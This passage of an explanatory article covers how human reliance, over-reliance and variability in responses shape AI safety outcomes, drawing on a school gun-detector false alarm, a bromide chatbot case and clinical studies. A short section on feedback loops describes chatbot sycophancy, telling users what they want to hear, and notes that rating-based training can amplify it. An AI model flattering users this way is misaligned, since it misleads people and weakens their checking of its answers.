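# How differences and changes in people's responses affect the safety of AI systems

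## What are the human responses on which an AI system's safety depends?

Human responses to an AI system include what people ask it, how far they believe its answers, whether they check those answers, what they do about them and how they rate them. When an AI gives advice, the same output can help, do nothing or cause harm, depending on the person who receives it. Even when an AI agent acts by itself, a person usually sets its task and approves some of its steps. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examined this dependence in cockpits and control rooms decades before chatbots existed.

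One example is a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Maryland. On the evening of October 20, 2025, Omnilert software that searches security-camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student outside the school. The student, Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. Within two minutes, two school safety officials and a colleague from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal, who had received the same alert, reported it at 7:17 to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that police pointed guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him.

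The Banner later reported that the state's inspector general for education had found causes besides judgement for the difference between the two responses. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to a video and enlarged the picture. Zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the cancellation message, and the principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police. The two people who responded also had different jobs. The district expected its safety staff to validate or cancel alerts and sent alerts to principals only for awareness. Charles County, another Maryland district with the same software, sends alerts only to its security team.

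### From the question to the feedback

A chatbot gives its user more chances to change the outcome than a gun detector does. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, includes the case of a man who had studied nutrition in college. After reading about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride), he decided to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and read there that bromide could replace it. For three months he used sodium bromide, bought online, instead of salt. He developed fatigue, insomnia and mild loss of coordination, which suggested bromide poisoning.

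The man's part began with his question. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so a good answer depends on whether the person asking plans to eat the bromide, and a chatbot may know that only if the person says so. He then had to interpret the reply. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that users can mistake polish for reliability.

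He could then accept the answer, reject it or check it, for example by asking a follow-up question or opening another source. What he did next determined how much harm resulted, since eating bromide for three months is much more harmful than eating it in one meal. The last response is feedback, which can be a rating or just a return visit. The timing of feedback matters because if he had rated the answer on the day he read it, before he had any symptoms, the developer would probably have recorded a satisfied user.

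A mistake at one of these points does not always decide the outcome. *The Human Factor in AI Safety* (Saberi, 2022) describes an office worker who trusts an email filter completely. If the filter misses a scam and the worker answers it, the company may suffer badly. But if the worker passes the message to a more careful colleague, the colleague may catch the scam.

### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is acting on an AI's output. Over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it, or not using it, when it is right. The distinction goes back to a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, which divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant over-reliance, and disuse meant neglecting a helpful machine. Abuse meant automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance, and the article blamed designers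 and managers for it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they trust little. In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, clinicians, most of them nurses, judged AI recommendations on short primary-care cases. They gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores on average but still accepted half of them. A developer who asked these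 clinicians only how much they trusted the system would not have learned how often they accepted wrong recommendations, which is the greater danger.

To measure reliance, experimenters often have people record an answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes, which covers the cases where exactly one of the two, the person or the AI, starts out right:

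| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

The rate of over-reliance is measured over cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and it is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer. If the person switches in five of 20 such cases, the rate is 25%. Researchers need the first answer because a person who agrees with an AI may have followed it or may have thought the same all along. For numerical estimates, they use the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves toward the AI's figure divided by the distance between their first figure and the AI's. Someone who starts at 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given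 the advice a weight of 0.5.

Both errors can occur in the same study. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI models. They missed 3.9% of the chances to gain from correct advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). Strong teams tended to under-rely on the models, while weak teams tended to over-rely. When the two models agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose from the 1.7% average to above 10%.

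This method works better for a diagnosis or a quiz question than for a long conversation. A chatbot's reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and career advice has no correct answer to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest judging reliance by outcomes, so that over-reliance means relying on a model and failing to reach the desired result. This lets researchers study more cases, but it also counts some bad luck as over-reliance, because a person can follow sound advice and still fail.

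One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Errors of omission are easy to overlook because they leave no bad recommendation to find afterwards.

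Joint performance is how well a person and an AI do together. It can be high even when people show no discernment. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well but, as Raees and Papangelis argue, is complying with the system rather than telling its good advice from its bad. Joint performance can also be lower than the AI's performance alone. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of dozens of experiments in which people with AI help did better, on average, than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

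### How responses vary

Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, conclude from their review that the quality of interaction with the same AI can vary between users and between contexts, and that this variability is likely to make outcomes unpredictable. If everyone erred in the same way, a developer could measure the errors once and allow for them. Response variability, meaning differences in how people react to the same AI, comes in three kinds.

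People differ in how much an AI's wrong advice misleads them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, so these figures do not measure the error rate of any real clinic. The gap between the groups is more informative, because they did about equally well when the suggestions were right.

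People with the same training can also respond differently in different situations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared groups of physicians who saw a language model's output in different formats. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw it in a list of possible diagnoses followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw the standard output followed wrong diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases. Part of this gap may be due to differences in the mix of errors between formats. Still, a hospital that changed only the format of its tool's output could not assume that its doctors would keep catching errors at the same rate.

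A person's responses can also change over time. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of using AI assistance. Anthis and colleagues refer to a similar division of trust into dispositional trust, which a person already has, situational trust, which depends on the circumstances, and learned trust, which comes from experience.

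These kinds of variability are hard to tell apart in practice. The nurses in the experiment often accepted wrong advice, whereas the 223 dermatologists in an earlier study by Küper and colleagues relied little on AI overall. The two groups had different training, but the dermatologists also classified images in their own specialty while the nurses read short written cases, so the comparison cannot show whether the people or the task made the difference.

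### How responses feed back

In a feedback loop, people's reactions to an AI change its later behaviour, which changes their reactions in turn. In the cases described so far, the AI stayed the same while people reacted to it.

The fastest feedback loop occurs within a single conversation. A user states a belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user then states a stronger version more confidently. The chatbot's next response draws on text that includes this stronger version. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, drives this loop. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that sycophancy discourages people from evaluating the chatbot's answers critically.

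People's responses also affect AI systems more slowly, through training. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of answers and train the model toward the kind they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that this training can amplify sycophancy. Other people's ratings can therefore shape how a chatbot responds to a user who never flatters it or asks for flattery.

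Another feedback loop runs through events outside the software. Anthis and colleagues give predictive policing as one example. If a system forecasts crime in a district, the police may patrol there more and record more offences, and those records become data for the next forecast. This loop can harm people who have never used the system, and the forecasts may still look accurate.

### The person as a safeguard

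A tool that people misread or ignore can be a safety problem as well as a usability problem. Usability and safety can also conflict, since an interface without friction is pleasant to use but, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, can foster over-reliance. Developers often name a person, the "human in the loop", as the safeguard against the AI's errors, and lawmakers have written human oversight into some AI laws. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert has maintained its system operated as designed at Kenwood, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The company's own monitoring staff had looked at the image and passed it on. Four teenagers who say that police detained them that evening sued the company, the county and school officials in November 2026, and the changes they seek concern what people do after the software makes a mistake. According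 to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* page, they want a court to bar the district from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its human reviewers catch 95 of them, so five get through. If the reviewers become less attentive and catch only 80, then 20 get through. That is four times as many, but a test of the software alone would show no change because the software is the same.

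The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect such slips in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She looked at automated industrial plants and aircraft, where designers had removed operators from routine control but kept them to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong. She argued that this leaves people with the work they are least able to do. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The skills needed for a takeover fade without practice, and a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. An automatic alarm can watch the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

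The half-hour limit comes from studies of people watching for rare signals and may not apply to someone reading a chatbot's reply. Bainbridge's deeper objection, which does apply, was that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. Better AI makes this problem more pressing, since Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as outputs become more convincing.

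Whether people will trust a system too much or too little is harder to predict. Parasuraman and Riley held that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system, and that these alarms often occur because its designers did not consider how rare the real danger is. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Baltimore County's schools received from Omnilert over two years required a call to the police. By that reasoning, staff would have been inclined to dismiss the Kenwood alert, but the principal acted on it.

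The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) asks designers to assume that users will behave unpredictably and to ensure that the system causes no harm whatever users do. This standard is very demanding for a system that gives warnings. Staff who had learned to ignore every alert would have spared Allen, but they would also have ignored an alert about a real gun.

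## How can the same AI be safe with one group of users and unsafe with another?

An AI's own accuracy determines how often its users receive wrong advice, but the users determine how often they act on it. For a yes-or-no question, one formula combines the two:

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the chance that the user accepts correct advice, and b is the chance that the user accepts wrong advice. The term p·a covers correct advice that the user accepts. The rest covers wrong advice that the user rejects, which leaves the correct answer because the question is yes-or-no. A user who accepts all advice has a = b = 1 and is as accurate as the AI.

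### Two invented groups

Take two invented groups of users. Group A accepts nearly everything, and Group B is more sceptical.

| | a | b | Joint accuracy at p = 0.90 | Joint accuracy at p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 89.2% | 62.8% |
| Group B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 87.0% | 78.0% |

When the AI is right 90% of the time, Group A does slightly better, because wrong advice is rare and Group B rejects a tenth of the right advice. When the AI is right only 60% of the time, Group B does better by 15 percentage points. The order reverses when the AI's accuracy, p, is about 0.86. At that point, Group A's gain from accepting more right advice (0.08p) equals its loss from accepting more wrong advice (0.50(1 − p)). A diagnostic tool could be right on 90% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, so the group that does better could change within a day. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes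 a mammogram experiment in which inexperienced and very experienced radiologists differed in much this way.

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it may be a poor measure of safety. In 1,000 cases at p = 0.90, Group A accepts 90 wrong answers and rejects 18 right ones, while Group B accepts 40 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Group B is the safer group despite its lower accuracy.

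A change in who uses the AI can also change the error rate of the whole system. Suppose 80% of the people who test the AI belong to Group B, but 80% of its users after release belong to Group A. At p = 0.60, the error rate rises from 25.0% in testing to 34.2% after release, although the model is the same. At p = 0.90, a developer who measured only accuracy would see an improvement, because the total error rate falls from 12.6% to 11.2%, but the number of wrong answers that people accept rises from 50 to 80 per 1,000 cases.

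### Discernment and willingness

The values of a and b depend partly on how well people do the task without help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with it. Let h be the person's accuracy without help, f the chance that they switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right and they are wrong, and g the chance that they switch when the AI is wrong and they are right. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, then a = h + (1 − h)·f and b = (1 − h) + h·g. Even someone who never switches (f = g = 0) ends up with the AI's wrong answer whenever they would have made the same mistake alone.

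Berger and colleagues then use signal detection theory to separate a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general reluctance to take advice. The ability is d′ = z(f) − z(g), where z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The reluctance is c = −½(z(f) + z(g)). Two people can have the same d′ but very different values of c, in which case the one with the lower c accepts more advice, both right and wrong.

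They applied this to ten earlier datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. The AIs were right 77% of the time. When an AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

The best way to improve people's use of the AI's advice differed between tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the AI was 87% accurate, so they would have done better just by accepting more of its advice. When judging whether book reviews were positive, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. They already accepted about the right amount of advice and could have improved further only by getting much better at telling which advice was right. Urging everyone to trust the AI more would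 therefore have helped people judge hotel reviews but probably made them worse at judging book reviews.

People who are good at a task are not necessarily good at using AI for it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in d′ or c between high and low performers.

### Do two checkers multiply safety?

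One argument for pairing a person with an AI is that a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it. Radpour (2026) applies this argument to laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objecting to a study that judged AI models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying laboratory hazards. If a human misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. On this calculation, adding even a weak AI cuts the number of missed hazards by more than half.

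The multiplication is valid only if the human is no more likely to miss a hazard that the AI has missed than any other hazard. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

joint misses = AI's miss rate × human's miss rate on the hazards that the AI missed

Suppose people check less carefully after the AI gives an "all clear" and so miss 50% of the hazards that it missed. The pair now misses 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of hazards, the same as the human alone. If people relax further and miss 70%, the pair misses 28%. The same AI could therefore cut missed hazards by more than half in a laboratory where people keep checking carefully, and raise them by 40% in one where people relax this much. As long as people act on all the AI's warnings, the pair cannot miss more hazards than the AI misses by itself, so an AI that missed 5% would be an improvement on this human even if nobody checked its all-clears.

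People do not always act on warnings either. If they dismiss 10% of the AI's correct warnings, the 8% in Radpour's calculation becomes 14%. Radpour recognises that the benefit depends on people acting on what the AI tells them, and says the most dangerous situation is when they defer to it uncritically. But the paper also claims that human and AI errors stay largely uncorrelated when the AI is an adviser, and it does not measure that correlation.

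Experiments with radiologists cast doubt on the assumption that people's errors are independent of the AI's. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI. For four patients with lung cancer, the supposed AI result was "normal". Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without the AI result and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the experimenters presented it. If the errors had been independent, the result would have made no difference. The pilot's analysis included five radiologists, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier mammography study of cancers that a computer aid had missed. Readers without the aid caught 46%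 of these cancers, and readers with it caught 21%.

A person and an AI can make the same mistake even when the person never sees the AI's answer, because some cases are hard for both. Berger and colleagues looked at cases that an AI got wrong and one person got right, then checked the answers of a second person who had worked without the AI. The second person made the same mistake as the AI 53% of the time.

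Data from real clinics are harder to interpret. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women screened in Germany. The software labelled more than half of the examinations "normal", but radiologists saw the label only if they chose to use the AI viewer. When they used it, they spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. Among examinations that the AI had labelled normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it. If the two groups of women were alike, radiologists using the viewer found about 16 fewer cancers than they would have found without it. But the groups may have differed, because radiologists decided case by case when to use the viewer.

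The viewer also warned radiologists when they had dismissed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious. Those warnings contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses, and cancer detection was 17.6% higher with the viewer after adjusting for differences between the groups. So if radiologists missed any cancers because they paid less attention after an all-clear, those were probably few compared with the cancers the warnings helped them find.

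Some readers are more critical of an AI than of a human. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a human. Eye-tracking results are mixed too. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* found that radiologists searched more of the lungs when a computer marked suspicious areas, but it cites a mammography study in which radiologists with AI support searched a smaller area yet were more accurate.

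### Why people might reasonably check less

People can check an AI's work less without being careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for a mistake in an AI's draft. Finding a mistake takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later. To minimise the expected total time, the worker stops checking when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. At that point, the chance that the draft still contains an undetected mistake is κ/(c − R), which does not include the AI's error rate.

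With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, 0.85% of drafts go out with a mistake, whether the AI errs in 10% of drafts or 2%. A better AI saves the worker time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it errs in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, when checking is no longer worthwhile. Differences between users matter more. Someone who needs 20 minutes on average to find a mistake would send out 3.4% of drafts with a mistake. A worker who believes that the AI errs in 1% of drafts when it actually errs in 10% would send out 8.5% with a mistake. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so its predictions about people are still hypotheses. The model also assumes that the worker bears or cares about the later consequences of mistakes, which often fall on somebody else.

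### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also mistake an AI's opinion for new evidence when it rests on what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83.1% if their errors are independent. If the AI had only repeated the doctor's reading of the same test, the probability would still be 6.5%. A doctor who believed it was 83.1% would be showing correlation neglect, the habit of treating related sources as independent.

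People seem to take an AI's agreement as confirmation. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that when one of two models agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other model's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Amin and colleagues describe the overlap with λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The person estimates a quantity, and the measure of failure is the expected squared error. With τ₀ for the precision of background knowledge, τ_H for that of the person's information and τ_A for that of the AI's, the errors are:

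- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person who sees the AI's judgement but ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent, and 2λτ_A/T² is the error added by their overlap. The smallest of the three errors determines whether to withhold the AI's judgement, show it or let the AI decide.

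If λ is below ½, showing the person the AI's judgement helps even when the AI is weak, because most of its information is new to them. With more overlap (λ above ½), showing a weak AI's judgement does harm, and it helps only once τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). For example, if τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.67, the person does best alone while τ_A is below 0.68 and does best with the AI's judgement while τ_A is between 0.68 and about 1.10. Above that, the AI does best alone. If λ exceeds 0.75 with the same τ₀ and τ_H, sharing the judgement is never the best option, however precise the AI is.

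Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend this to yes-or-no questions and add trust, β, which is the weight a person gives the AI's evidence (β = 1 is full weight). τ_H and τ_A measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence are. A person who ignores the overlap, λ, adds their own evidence to β times the AI's. Seeing the AI's judgement lowers this person's accuracy if τ_A is less than τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β, which is possible only when λ is greater than 1 − β/2.

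Less trust can therefore protect people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know. Suppose that τ_H = 1, τ_A = 0.3 and λ = 0.7. The person alone is right 76.0% of the time. Giving the AI's judgement full weight (β = 1) lowers accuracy to 75.8%, but giving it half weight (β = 0.5) raises accuracy to 76.3%. The person still counts the shared evidence twice but gives the second count less weight. With a strong AI, the same caution makes the pair less accurate. At λ = 0.5, the AI alone outperforms the pair once it is 1.41 times as capable as the person if the person gives it half weight, but it must be 1.62 times as capable if the person gives it full weight.

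The protective effect in this example is small, and Kong and colleagues did not observe it in their data. They analysed ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered test questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. They estimated β at 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only if λ is above about 0.86, and their estimates of λ were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. In this setting, under-trust mainly meant that good advice went unused. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. A simulated rule that relied more on GPT-4o raised the pair's score to 87.7%. A similar rule for Llama lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because it could not take Llama's reasoning into account, as the workers could.

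These thresholds also hold only if people ignore the overlap completely. Kong and colleagues rejected that assumption using their data, although they could not show how much of the overlap workers allowed for. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, but they assume that, as it improves, λ stays the same and people never learn to use it better. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. If people turned their attention to evidence that the AI lacks, λ would fall and they could remain useful for longer.

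A designer who wanted to use these models to choose when to show advice would also have to decide how bad each kind of error is. The rule for yes-or-no questions treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so a clinic more worried about missed cancers would need different thresholds. Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates come from online workers answering test questions and may not apply to medicine or hiring, where a mistaken recommendation to automate could do harm.

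## Which people are most likely to be led into error by an AI?

Under the joint accuracy formula, one group of users can adopt more of an AI's errors than another for two reasons. The group may accept more of the wrong advice it receives (a higher b), or the AI may give it more wrong advice (a lower p). Medical experiments have mostly measured the first, and tests of chatbots with invented users have measured the second.

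### Lay people and written explanations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared people with very different amounts of medical training. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone saw an AI that was right about ten of the moles and wrong about two. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. A group of 320 medical students did the same task as the physicians.

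Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The simplest gave the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heat map of the image regions behind the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The order also varied. In the human-first version, people recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and answered again. In the AI-first version, they saw the output immediately and reconsidered after it disappeared.

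Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The effect of each display on their accuracy, in percentage points, was:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Average in the experiment | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
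| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The figures in every column but the last come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Xu then gave rounded figures for written explanations, 13% and 21%, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI.

The last column is calculated from the first two. If the AI is right with probability p, written explanations change accuracy by 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) points, which is zero when p is about 0.61. Compared with the prediction alone, they raise accuracy by 4.8 points more when the AI is right and lower it by 6.5 points more when it is wrong. They therefore do worse than the prediction alone only when p is below about 0.575, which is barely better than chance on a two-way choice. Nobody would knowingly release a tool that inaccurate, but one that is right 83% of the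 time overall could be that inaccurate on an unusual kind of mole. The calculation assumes that people would follow a bad AI as readily as they followed this one.

Written explanations gave lay people the highest average accuracy of the four displays. In 1,000 cases at the experiment's accuracy, people shown explanations would give about 40 more right answers when the AI was right than people shown only its prediction, and about 11 more wrong answers when it was wrong. The explanations would still do more harm than good if each of those 11 errors were more than 3.7 times as bad as each of the 40 avoided, which is plausible if the 11 include missed melanomas. The AI also helped mainly with harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Half the images showed melanomas, so the overall gain of about six points implies a gain of only about one point on melanomas.

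After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimate the extra loss from written explanations at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. One example illustrates the proposed cause. The AI wrongly labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, but a reader without training could not judge how much of it a harmless mole can have. Lay people trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound confident, so more cautious explanations might mislead fewer people.

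### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians caught the AI's errors. Xu says in the article that this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the AI's reasons to form an opinion.

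Physicians may be harder to mislead than lay people, but this experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Without the AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not reduce their accuracy much. If people's unaided accuracy was the same on the cases the AI got wrong as on the rest, lay people with written explanations lost about 30% of the right answers they would otherwise have given (21.1 out of 69.7). At the same rate, physicians' accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points. About half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI, and together they would have had about 22 right answers to lose on those cases, or five or six for each display.

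The difference in tasks adds to the problem. A lay person who doubted the AI had only one other answer to choose, while a physician still had to think of the right disease. A physician could therefore recognize that a prediction was wrong and get no credit for doing so.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much people's answers without the AI matter when measuring over-reliance. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without an AI, four weeks apart. In the cases where the AI was wrong, 93 of their final diagnoses (77.5%) matched its wrong answer, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had gone from right to wrong. Counting agreement with a wrong AI therefore exaggerates the harm, but the dermatology experiment's measure, lost accuracy, misses people who swap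 one wrong answer for another and may become more confident in it.

Other experiments give less reason to think that training protects people. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed far more lung cancers after an AI gave a false "normal" result. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag the cancer. These readers were working in their own specialty and were accurate enough for their performance to fall a lot.

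The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues report that students relied more on the AI than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They classed participants as "deferential" if their final answers were right only on cases that the AI got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

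This second measure is weak evidence, because a person can be counted as "deferential" without paying any attention to the AI. Everyone saw at least two wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of failing every case that the AI got wrong. At 30% accuracy, the chance would be about 42%. Students could therefore have a higher share of "deferential" participants just because they know less dermatology.

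The same objection applies to Xu's conclusion that the people with most to gain from AI are often the easiest to lead astray. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI, against 72.5% for the others. But a lay person who ignores the AI and is right 65.8% of the time has an 11.7% chance of failing both cases that the AI gets wrong, compared with 7.6% for someone who is right 72.5% of the time. Some of the link between low skill and deference therefore comes from how deference is defined.

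The order of the steps may matter for experts too. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's written explanation first than when they answered first. With about 19 physicians in each combination of display and order, that is about four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders in either experiment.

### Experience does not predict who benefits

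In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience predicts which doctors an AI will help, as it might if inexperienced people are easier to mislead. The study used 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings was present. Their error was the distance between their answer and a reference probability, and the effect of the AI was the error without it minus the error with it.

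The effect of AI on the radiologists' errors varied widely, from a worsening of 1.3 points to an improvement of 1.4. Without AI, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14. After a correction for chance variation, the half who gained most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36.

None of the three factors, years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, predicted which radiologists would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three in one model, the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.070 points and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.091, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

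Skill did not reliably predict benefit either, although a simpler analysis would have suggested that weaker radiologists gained more. The error comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose that an AI has no effect at all. A radiologist's measured error without it is U = s + e, where s is their true average error and e is luck. Their error with it is A = s + e′, with fresh luck e′. The apparent benefit is then U − A = e − e′. Someone who was unlucky in the first round has a high U and also seems to benefit, because e is part of both numbers. A regression of benefit on unaided error gives a slope of

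var(e) / (var(s) + var(e))

which is the share of the variation in unaided scores that is due to luck. If luck explains a third of it, the slope is 0.33 for an AI that does nothing.

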